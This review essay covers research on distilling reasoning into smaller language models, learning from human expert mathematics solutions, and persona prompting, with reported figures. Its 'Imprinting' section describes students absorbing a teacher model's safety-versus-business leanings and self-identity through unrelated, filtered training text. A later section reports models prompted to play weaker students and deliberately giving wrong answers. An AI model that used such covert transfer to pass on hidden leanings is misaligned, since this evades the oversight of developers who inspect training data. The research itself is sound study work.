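| Unaltered solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

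Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit, although every step was still there and concerned the right problem. The students trained on shuffled steps sounded like reasoning models. More than 92% of their responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. A student trained with two thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original and wrote nine times as much, but scored 53.5%, lower than before training.

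Li and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that structure matters and content has little effect. Training on unaltered solutions added 9.6 points, while training on solutions with wrong answers added 6.4, a third less. Scrambling 70% of the digits removed nearly half the benefit. A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain mostly sound steps, so the wrong-answer condition is a milder test of content than it seems. Still, the student evidently learned a good deal from the sequence of steps, including when to check a result and when to abandon an approach.

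Knowing when to doubt a result is part of judgment, and here the student learned it by imitation. This knowledge was separate from the habit of saying "wait", since the student could have either without the other. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that imitating the process of thinking aloud can be a form of reasoning, because the model uses its own text to test and correct its next steps. They expect such reasoning to be brittle, since the model lacks common sense and experience of the world.

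Small models trained this way sometimes copy the form of the stronger model's reasoning without solving the problem. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeated themselves or kept reflecting and never gave an answer. In one example, a model got stuck when asked to hint at a degree in computer science without using either word.

### Whether students work the way their teacher does

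A student that solves more problems may still approach them differently from its teacher. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, measured a model's effort by the length of its reasoning and compared it with the time people took on the same problems. They tested R1, six students distilled from it and six comparable undistilled models on six tasks, ranging from arithmetic and syllogisms to everyday judgments about causes.

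R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. Distillation made the students' effort less like a person's, with a correlation of 0.34 against 0.53 for the comparison models. It also improved their answers. The students' average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 85.7% for the comparison models, and on syllogisms it was 96.4%, compared with 83.9%.

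Training on R1's reasoning didn't make the students' effort more like R1's either. They wrote about as much as R1 overall, but the amount they wrote on each problem correlated with R1's at only 0.32, versus 0.39 for the comparison models. That difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but there is no sign that the students learned which problems are hard for R1.

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to students writing about 2.44 times their usual length, however hard the problem is, but this can't be the whole explanation. The study correlates the logarithm of length with the logarithm of human time, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, leaving the correlation unchanged. The students must also have changed how much they wrote on some problems relative to others. The comparison models also differed from the models the students were built from. For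 example, DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from the plain mathematics model, but the study compared it with a version further trained to follow instructions.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared two coding agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a student model trained on records of Claude's work. The student used every kind of action its teacher did, but it shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use when it succeeded and 19.3% when it failed. The paper suggests that copying the teacher's procedure could improve success rates. A difference of about one percentage point is very weak support for that, and it suggests that the student's successes depended mostly on something else.

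### Whether the student already had the ability

Gudibande and colleagues' account of fine-tuning suggests another explanation for the reasoning results. The students may already have been able to solve these problems, and the teacher's text may only have brought out that ability. In that case, imitation would have taught them the habit of working at length but would not have passed on any judgment.

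Some of the evidence fits this. Li and colleagues got similar results when they trained fewer than 5% of the student's parameters, a method that earlier research had found poor at adding knowledge. They also gave untrained models several attempts at each problem and picked the best one by checking them against the right answer. With 2 to 16 attempts, the untrained models did about as well as the distilled models did in one. Models that rarely solved a problem even with many attempts gained little from distillation.

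But the distilled student had no checker. A model that solves a problem once in sixteen attempts and can't identify the correct attempt is of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer. If distillation lets it succeed on the first attempt, its judgment has improved, even if it could already have produced the solution by luck.

To test the reply more precisely, researchers distinguish accuracy, the chance of success in one attempt, from capability, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a question in one attempt, then

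chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Average accuracy and the share of questions solved within 256 attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one question 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Its average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each question, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, and afterwards it can solve only the first.

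Distillation appears to do more than draw out a model's existing abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers stayed well ahead of the original model, even when both had many attempts. The paper attributes this to new reasoning patterns learned from R1.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, attribute capability gains from distillation to new knowledge. They trained a student only on the teacher's responses to questions the student could already answer at least occasionally, so that the responses would teach ways of reasoning but few new facts. The student's accuracy rose, but its capability didn't, and it did worse on the hardest questions. DeepSeek's own distilled model, trained on 800,000 samples, improved on both measures. But the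 two students differed in more than knowledge, because DeepSeek's also learned from reasoning about problems it previously had no chance of solving.

Another of their experiments suggests that the teacher does add something. They trained a copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which raised its score on new mathematics problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct solutions raised its score to only 63.4%, while fine-tuning it on the improved copy's solutions instead raised it to 74.2%.

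Both sets of solutions came from versions of the same model, so the improved copy had no extra facts to pass on. If the student had only needed to do more often what it sometimes did already, training on its own correct solutions should have worked nearly as well. The student learned something from the better solutions that helped it solve new problems, and imitation alone recovered almost all of the gain from reinforcement learning.

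*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) also found reasoning-related patterns of internal activity that were unique to distilled models. This is weaker evidence, because a new pattern could be a different way of triggering an ability the model already had.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a dispute, with recent results on both sides, about whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it could already do. If it doesn't, the teacher's judgment was also drawn out of an earlier model, and the objection applies to the teacher as much as to the student.

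The reply is therefore partly right. A student needs the relevant knowledge, either from its earlier training or from the text it imitates, and a few thousand examples won't supply much of it. If the student has that knowledge, imitation can teach it to use what it knows better. A model that imitates a specialist in an obscure field may lack the knowledge, and could end up like the 2023 copies of ChatGPT.

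### Decisions and claimed identity

Any two good models will agree on the right answer to a mathematics problem, whether or not one was trained on the other's answers, so choices between competing aims are a better test of whether a model has copied another's judgment. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that weighed human safety against business goals differently. In test scenarios that forced a choice, one version avoided the risk of harming people 56% of the time and the other 25%.

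Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that both could answer correctly and trained students on the correct answers. None of this text contained harmful requests or refusals, yet the students took on their teachers' leanings. One 7-billion-parameter student avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other. A student model from a different developer showed a similar gap, 52% against 28%.

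Part of the leaning came from the about 2% of positions in the answers where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training cut the gap from 28 to 20 points for one student and from 23 to 10 for the other. The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the answers, so it didn't depend on the teacher's exact wording.

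This is the most direct evidence in the distillation research that a student can pick up a teacher's tendency in decisions from text on unrelated subjects. But when the teachers were built from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and one of the three students showed almost no difference. The students' willingness to comply with openly harmful requests also didn't consistently follow their teachers'. The test compares only how often student and teacher choose safety, not whether they do so in the same scenarios.

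It's also unclear how far the result extends to human experts. In earlier experiments, a teacher model passed traits to a student through strings of numbers, but Nature Asia reported that this worked mainly when both were the same model. Tang and Yen showed that a leaning can pass between different models through ordinary answers. A human expert differs from a language model far more than two language models differ from each other, so a person's text may carry less of this kind of information.

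In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026), Zhong found that students trained on a model's answers often start to identify themselves as that model. One student called itself GPT 45.5% of the time after training on human answers and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's. A follow-up experiment in August 2026 separated the teacher's manner from its identity by having the teacher imitate a different model.

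Researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 1,000 requests in the style of the other two, following either an instruction or three unlabeled examples. They removed explicit references to identity from the answers and fine-tuned three student models on them in 36 training runs. To measure which teacher the students wrote like, they used a classifier that could tell the three teachers' normal answers apart 82.1% of the time.

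The writing of students trained on these imitations moved 10.64 percentage points toward the imitated model, compared with students trained on the same teachers' normal answers. They claimed to be that model only 0.28 points more often, a difference indistinguishable from zero. They still identified as the model that had written the answers 17.7 points more often than students trained on human text did. The teachers' imitations were only partial, moving their own writing 13.71 points. But the three-example method produced much stronger imitations than the instruction did, without making students any more likely to claim the imitated identity.

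The students had therefore learned to write like one model while calling themselves by another's name. But the name a student uses doesn't show whose judgment it learned, because it could call itself GPT and still make the decisions Claude would make. A test of judgment would need choices on which the two models reliably differ, perhaps conflicts between safety and business goals like Tang and Yen's.

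## Models trained on expert solutions to hard mathematics problems

DeepSeek trained its distilled models on text in which R1 had written out its attempts, checks and abandoned approaches. Human experts rarely publish anything like that. A mathematician may fill a notebook with failed ideas and then publish only the one-page proof that worked. The proof doesn't show how the mathematician found the approach, what else they tried or how they checked the result. Training on such proofs therefore gives a model the results of good judgment but little evidence of how the expert exercised it.

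Expert solutions would be most useful for problems that no available model can solve. Distillation needs a teacher model that can already solve them, and reinforcement learning needs the model being trained to succeed occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, tested whether a few hundred solutions written by people could teach a model instead. They wanted a method that works with little data because one expert solution to a very hard problem could cost more than $1,000.

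### Two sets of solutions and one score

The first set came from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Mendes and colleagues took 903 problems from 1985 to 2023 and kept the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model, failed to solve in 32 attempts. Members of an online problem-solving community wrote the solutions, often several per problem, so a model trained on them imitates a group of strong solvers.

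The second set has 669 olympiad proof problems, with solutions from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the US International Mathematical Olympiad team. A proof has no final number for a program to check, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't use these problems.

The researchers scored models by pass@k, the usual name for capability, or at least one success in k attempts. Nobody knows a model's true chance of solving a problem, so they estimated pass@k from n = 128 attempts, of which c were correct:

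pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If 2 of the 128 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1.6%, pass@64 is about 75% and pass@128 is 100%.

### What direct imitation did

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on the 417 solutions raised its scores on the problems they solve but lowered its scores on new ones. The new problems came from AIME 2024 and 2025 and from two harder collections, BeyondAIME and IMO-AnswerBench.

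*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) reports a similar failure with 738 problems, chosen because a small Qwen model had not solved them in 512 attempts. Fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered two models' scores on most of five benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did not change their scores, because the models never produced a correct answer to reward.

Memorization of a small training set can't fully explain the harm, so something about the experts' text must also matter. Models can train on equally small sets of their own correct solutions with little loss in performance. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to 935 problems, and its score on the MATH-500 test fell only from 95.2% to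 95.1%.

### Steps left out and steps forced

Mendes and colleagues blame two kinds of shortcut. The experts' own solutions contain didactic shortcuts, which are steps an expert leaves out because human readers can supply them. When a model rewrites those solutions in more detail, it introduces rationalization shortcuts, which are weak steps written to reach a result it has already seen.

An expert's solution can leave out both steps and the reason for choosing a method. Suppose the problem is to find the largest positive integer n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. An expert might write, "n³ + 100 leaves −900 on division by n + 10, so n + 10 divides 900 and n = 890." The expert has found the remainder by substituting −10 for n, which gives −1,000 + 100 = −900, but hasn't shown this step. The expert also hasn't said that the largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, or why anyone would think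 of dividing. A practised reader fills this in easily. A language model does much of its calculation by writing it out, so if it learns to jump straight to "−900", it may jump to a wrong number on the next problem.

Suppose a model is given the answer, 890, and has to write a derivation. It might write, "n + 10 is probably a round number, so let's try 900. Then n = 890, and 890³ + 100 = 704,969,100, which is 900 × 783,299. The answer is 890." The arithmetic is right, but the derivation neither explains the choice of 900 nor rules out a larger n. A student that learns this habit will have no way to choose which number to try on a new problem. In an example from Mendes and colleagues, the model dropped the irrational part of a result to match the known answer.

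Lee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure the damage from rationalization. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 problems twice, once without seeing the answers and once given each answer and told to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only correct solutions and trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written with the answers given scored 78.9% on MATH-500 and 44.4% on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The other copy scored 95.1% and 71.7%.

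Most of the harm came from the instruction. When the answer stayed visible but the model had to derive the result first, the student recovered to 90.7%, and with more neutral instructions it reached about 94%. The worst training solutions stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, and a student trained only on these scored 64.2%.

A model also expresses less doubt in its reasoning when it can see a solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on 100 problems. Its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait" and "maybe". When the model was shown a full solution, including the reasoning behind it, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution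 in view lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 20.2%, while fine-tuning on 800 unaided responses lowered it only to 51.0%.

A published human solution is less complete than the text that caused this damage. When Kim and colleagues showed the model only the final write-up, without the reasoning, it still wrote 12,036 tokens and used 159.8 words expressing doubt. The model still had most of the work to do, so an expert's one-page proof may suppress less of a model's own reasoning than one would expect from these scores.

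These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a student model lost only about a third of its gain when words such as "wait" were deleted from the training text. The difference is probably that deleting "wait" from a finished solution leaves the check that followed it. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models had to reason without expressing doubt from the start, so they probably checked less. After fine-tuning on 800 of its own correct solutions written this way, a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024.

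### Expanding the solution before imitating it

Mendes and colleagues call their remedy Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). "Distribution aligned" means the training text should resemble what the model would write anyway, while still following the expert's approach.

DAIL starts by having a frozen copy of the model being trained expand the expert's solution. The copy is given both the problem and the solution, and is prompted to reason as if solving the problem for the first time, show every step and never mention the solution. The expanded texts for the AIME problems were about four times as long as the originals.

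This was enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, kept referring to the solution despite the prompt and corrected itself less often than usual. For Qwen3, the student and teacher therefore chose the tokens jointly. At each position, the student proposed a token after seeing only the problem and the text so far. The token was kept if the teacher gave it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the teacher drew a token from its own probabilities.

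The student has limited influence on the text because its proposed token is kept only when the teacher gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, and at most one token can meet that threshold. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.85 and the student gives it 0.5. The token then appears 92.5% of the time, compared with 85% if the teacher generated the text alone. The procedure mainly makes the teacher's less likely choices rarer, which may be how it reduces stray references to the solution.

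The expanded text can still contain rationalization shortcuts, because the teacher knows where it is going. DAIL tries to avoid teaching these with a third copy of the model, which sees only a list of results from the expert's solution, including the final answer if there is one. In the divisibility problem, that list might be 890 and 900. This copy is likely to jump from one result to the next because it has nothing to connect them. The training loss compares the student with both copies at each token t of the expanded text:

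L = Σ [KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ × KL(student ‖ shortcut copy)]

KL is the divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities, and the sum runs over all t. The first term moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's. The second has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the student's predictions move away from the shortcut copy's. The researchers set γ to 0.1, so the first term has a much stronger effect than the second. Researchers call this type of loss contrastive.

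The contrastive loss discourages shortcuts only slightly. Suppose that at some point the teacher assigns equal probability to jumping to "900" and working out the remainder, while the shortcut copy assigns the jump 90%. Ordinary imitation would train the student to jump 50% of the time, while the contrastive loss would train it to jump about 44% of the time.

### Gains and their limits

The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did before and after DAIL training on the 417 AIME problems.

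| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The trained model solved more problems at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128), but it was no better on a single attempt (pass@1). Reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 other problems instead raised pass@1 on AIME to 12.0% and lowered pass@128 to 41.7%. Expert solutions seem to have given the model more approaches to try without teaching it how to choose the right one, and that choice is a large part of expertise.

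The contrastive loss accounts for a small part of the improvement. BeyondAIME has 100 problems, so the gain from 41.0% to 46.0% is five more problems solved. Training on the expanded solutions with only the pull toward the teacher reached 44.0%, so the push away from shortcuts added two problems.

Training on Chen's proofs mainly made Qwen3 more efficient. At pass@128, the trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions did about as well as the original models did with twice as many tokens. But the researchers capped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens or fewer, while these models can write tens of thousands. A cap that low favors models that reason briefly, so the test doesn't show that the trained models can solve more problems when given enough tokens.

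Scores on GPQA-Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, hardly changed. Qwen3's pass@1 changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points, depending on the token limit, and Qwen2.5's rose from 34.1% to 35.1%. Qwen3's pass@128 rose by up to 3.1 points, but that means little because random guessing among four options would almost certainly find the right answer within 128 attempts. Training on olympiad proofs did not harm the models' performance in science, but there is no good evidence that it helped.

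HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, is closer to the work of most professionals. After DAIL training on 1,529 examples, Qwen2.5's total score on the hard questions stayed at 0.16, even though the teacher in this experiment had seen the grading criteria as well as the expert's answer. Qwen2.5's communication score rose from 0.59 to 0.63 and its accuracy score only from 0.31 to 0.32, while its score for following instructions fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

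DAIL also needs a model that is already fairly good at the subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, solved 24% of BeyondAIME problems within 128 attempts both before and after training, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. A lack of knowledge also held back the models that imitated ChatGPT.

### Other ways to infer unwritten reasoning

Several other groups have tried to reconstruct the thinking behind finished text, in mathematics and elsewhere. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe human writing as the compressed result of a longer thought process in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They had GPT-4o-mini insert missing background and reasoning into mathematical web pages, then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the result. The model scored 25.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages. Training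 on pages that GPT-4o-mini had only rewritten as step-by-step explanations gave 19.4%, so much of the gain came from having a stronger model explain the material.

Fiction and essays have no correct answer to check. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, looked for the reasoning that best predicts a good existing text. A model drafts a plan for the text, then rewrites the plan one segment at a time, keeping whichever version makes the existing text most probable. Wang and colleagues built 20,000 examples this way and report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them, along with other reasoning data, competed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on writing tests.

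In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to add an overall plan to the start of each of 1.8 million scientific papers and a passage of deliberation before each section. They left the original sections unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the expanded papers averaged up to 54.3 on four writing benchmarks, compared with 52.1 for one trained on the original papers. Other language models assigned those scores, and the researchers say evaluation by human judges is still needed.

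Telling a model not to reveal an answer it can see may increase the answer's influence on its reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this influence by how much more certain a model became about each next token when the answer was in its prompt. The instruction reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer but increased its influence on the next token. DAIL's prompt contains a similar instruction, which is another reason to expect rationalization in its expanded solutions. Peng and colleagues instead had the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without values. Training on reasoning that followed such outlines improved scores by up to 10 points over training on reasoning written under the instruction not to reveal the answer.

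### Whose reasoning the student learns

Many thought processes could produce the same finished text. Wang and colleagues' search selects the one that makes the text easiest for a model to predict, which could easily be a plan that never occurred to the writer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how the writers of the papers they used actually deliberated.

The style of the reconstructed thinking clearly comes from the model. Xu and colleagues had three Qwen models of different sizes reconstruct the thinking behind the same 10,000 papers. The smallest tended to use "imagine" and "walking through", the middle one "okay" and "wait", and the largest "however" and "critical reader". The middle model used "okay" about nine times as often as the largest. Sometimes researchers supply the style. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025), the prompt for recreating an expert's thoughts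 suggests phrases such as "Wait, what was that formula again?" Such phrases in the training data are not evidence of whether the expert hesitated.

In DAIL, the expert supplies the main ideas, such as dividing by n + 10, and the model fills in the steps between them. Some evidence suggests that the expert's ideas matter. When Mendes and colleagues trained the model on reasoning it had written toward the final answer without seeing the expert's solution, its scores on new problems fell. But this training used ordinary imitation instead of the contrastive loss, so the missing solution may not explain the whole difference.

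For Qwen3, the researchers also kept only the first 256 tokens of each expanded proof. That is enough to choose an approach and begin on it, but rarely enough to finish an olympiad proof, so Qwen3 mostly learned from Chen how to start. No method can recover an expert's dead ends from a written solution that omits them, so the model invented any false starts in the expanded text.

One way to get the thoughts missing from expert solutions is to ask experts to write them down. In Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, experienced competition solvers wrote out their thinking on 50 problems in detail. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on their solutions solved 5.5% of 256 competition problems on a single attempt. The same model fine-tuned instead on solutions to those 50 problems by QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, solved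 19.3%.

The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They added headings such as "But wait...", tried simpler cases first and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of this helped, and a model trained on the last version scored 4.5%. Having a language model edit that version raised the score to as much as 10.0%.

Du and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' solutions were harder to learn from because their styles varied, while QwQ's were uniform. The student model was also from Alibaba, so QwQ's text may have been closer to what the student would already write. Neither possibility implies that the volunteers reasoned badly. On simpler tasks that follow a fixed pattern, *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that training on a model's explanations worked as well as training on ten times as many written by people. A model may learn more from a weaker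 reasoner whose text resembles its own than from a stronger one whose text is unfamiliar.

The experiment also didn't capture the volunteers' thinking as it happened. Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and often state a conclusion before the steps that led to it. Recording experts while they work, as some alignment proposals suggest, would at least preserve the approaches they tried and abandoned. Even then, tests like those of Mendes and colleagues wouldn't show whether a student model had learned the expert's judgment, because it could do well on them by solving every problem in a way the expert never would.

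## Prompting a model to play an expert or a named person

A persona prompt such as "You are an experienced cardiologist" does not change the model's parameters, so it adds no medical knowledge beyond what the sentence contains. It can only shift the model toward some of its existing ways of answering.

An expert persona could, in principle, raise a model's accuracy by changing how often it uses each way of answering it has learned. Suppose a model has learned two ways of answering medical questions, one from textbooks that is right 90% of the time and one from online forums that is right 60% of the time. If it uses each half the time, it is right 75% of the time. A cardiologist persona that raised the share of textbook answers to 80% would raise its accuracy to 84%. But developers already train assistants to answer correctly. A model that gives textbook answers 95% of the time without a persona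 is right 88.5% of the time, and a persona that made it always give textbook answers would add only 1.5 points.

### Expert personas and accuracy

Some early evidence for expert personas came from *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), which tested Vicuna-13B, an early imitation of ChatGPT, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompt asked the model which answer it would choose if it were a particular expert. Vicuna did best as an expert in the question's subject, worse as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one.

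This ranking doesn't show that the matching persona helped, because the experiment had no condition without a persona, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*. The same ranking would appear whether playing a physicist made a model better at physics or playing a historian made it worse. The neutral roles that Salewski and colleagues used for comparison included "average student", which could also lower accuracy.

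Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added the missing comparison with a prompt that assigns no role. They tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models from four families. None of the roles did significantly better than the prompt without a role, and some did worse. Roles from the question's field did slightly better than other roles, which fits the ranking Salewski and colleagues found.

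Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers. Methods for picking the role in advance often did no better than choosing at random. When 162 roles each answer a four-option question, at least one will usually be right by luck, so the rise in accuracy is weak evidence of expertise.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, mathematics and logic. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The average effects were tiny, with each step from an unrelated field toward the question's own field adding 0.2 percentage points.

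Personas that another model had tailored to each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", produced significant gains. But these personas also name the topic, and that hint may account for some of the gain. For example, one of the mathematics personas was an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which reveals the concept needed to answer the question.

Giving the model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favorite color, also changed its accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. That was with the most harmful of several names or colors on a single task, so the typical effect is much smaller. Still, a real expert's favorite color would not affect their answers at all.

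Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. They studied six models and 12 personas, eight of them experts in areas such as mathematics and writing. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona prompt and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. The models trained most heavily to follow such prompts lost the most accuracy, which supports this explanation.

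### When framing matters more than facts

Personas can make answers look more expert without making them more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles. The 38 roles covered six fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers out of 5. The table compares answers given with no role, with a general expert role, and with a role that a retrieval system had matched to the question.

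| Rating | No role | General expert | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |

The matched roles helped slightly when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, raising the average rating over all criteria from 4.38 to 4.40. On questions that asked for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, the average fell from 4.44 to 4.32. Caution like a doctor's is useful in advice but mostly gets in the way of an explanation.

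Hu and colleagues found a similar division. On a test where a model judge rates answers out of 10, expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered scores for coding by the same amount. In one writing task, a model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, it asked for general thoughts. With a writing expert persona, it added a subject line and asked specifically about the data analysis, the presentation and the conclusions. The judge gave the first email a 7 and the second a 9. Writing the second email took a better idea of what such an email should contain, but no new facts.

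The case for personas is strongest in tasks where a role can convey standards that the user hasn't spelled out. Someone who asks for feedback "like a professor" is specifying what to look for and how critical to be. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested this on real requests in which users had assigned a role. They gave eight models each request with and without the role, and a model judge scored both answers against the same checklist.

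On a five-point scale, the role raised expert depth by about 1 point for four Qwen models and about 0.4 for GPT-5.4, but not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after the researchers adjusted for answer length. Human raters also agreed closely with the judge's depth scores, so the result is not just an artifact of using one model as the judge.

One user wanted Python code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the answer described a generic prediction program. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries. A data scientist wouldn't necessarily know that, and the prompt didn't mention it. The model already had the medical knowledge, and the role made the model more likely to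 use it. Deciding that a fact matters to a case is part of judgment, so a persona can sometimes improve a model's judgment without adding to its knowledge.

The improvement came with drawbacks. In every model, the share of answers that met explicit requirements, such as a word count or a forbidden word, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Most models also added more unsupported details, such as statistics and the names of institutions, largely because their answers were longer. Whether the answers became more correct depended on which model judged them. Ji and colleagues didn't compare the roles with a plain request for expert-level detail, which might have worked as well.

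### Playing someone less able

To repeat an expert's mistakes, a model may have to suppress correct answers it could otherwise give. Researchers have tested this ability by prompting models to play weak students.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 100 grade-school math problems. They described a middle-school student who makes careless errors, counts on their fingers and gives up easily, and told each model to make realistic mistakes. In another condition, the model also checked its answer against the description and then revised the answer. The table shows how often each model's final answers were correct.

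| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |

When playing a student, OpenAI's o1 copied the student's manner but kept its own ability. Its reasoning as a weak student differed clearly from its reasoning as a strong one, with an average contrast of 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, but it got the same problems right in both roles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was able to do badly when asked. However, the experiment didn't compare its answers with a real student's, and a model can choose wrong answers that no student would give.

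Models prompted to play students match real students poorly. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested 11 models on 489 questions from a national US school assessment. Prompts that specified a grade changed the models' scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched average students across subjects and grades.

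In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B play individual students on the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The weakest third of the real students answered 22% of questions correctly, and the strongest third 61%. The model scored between 78% and 83% for every group, even when the prompt included the student's past results.

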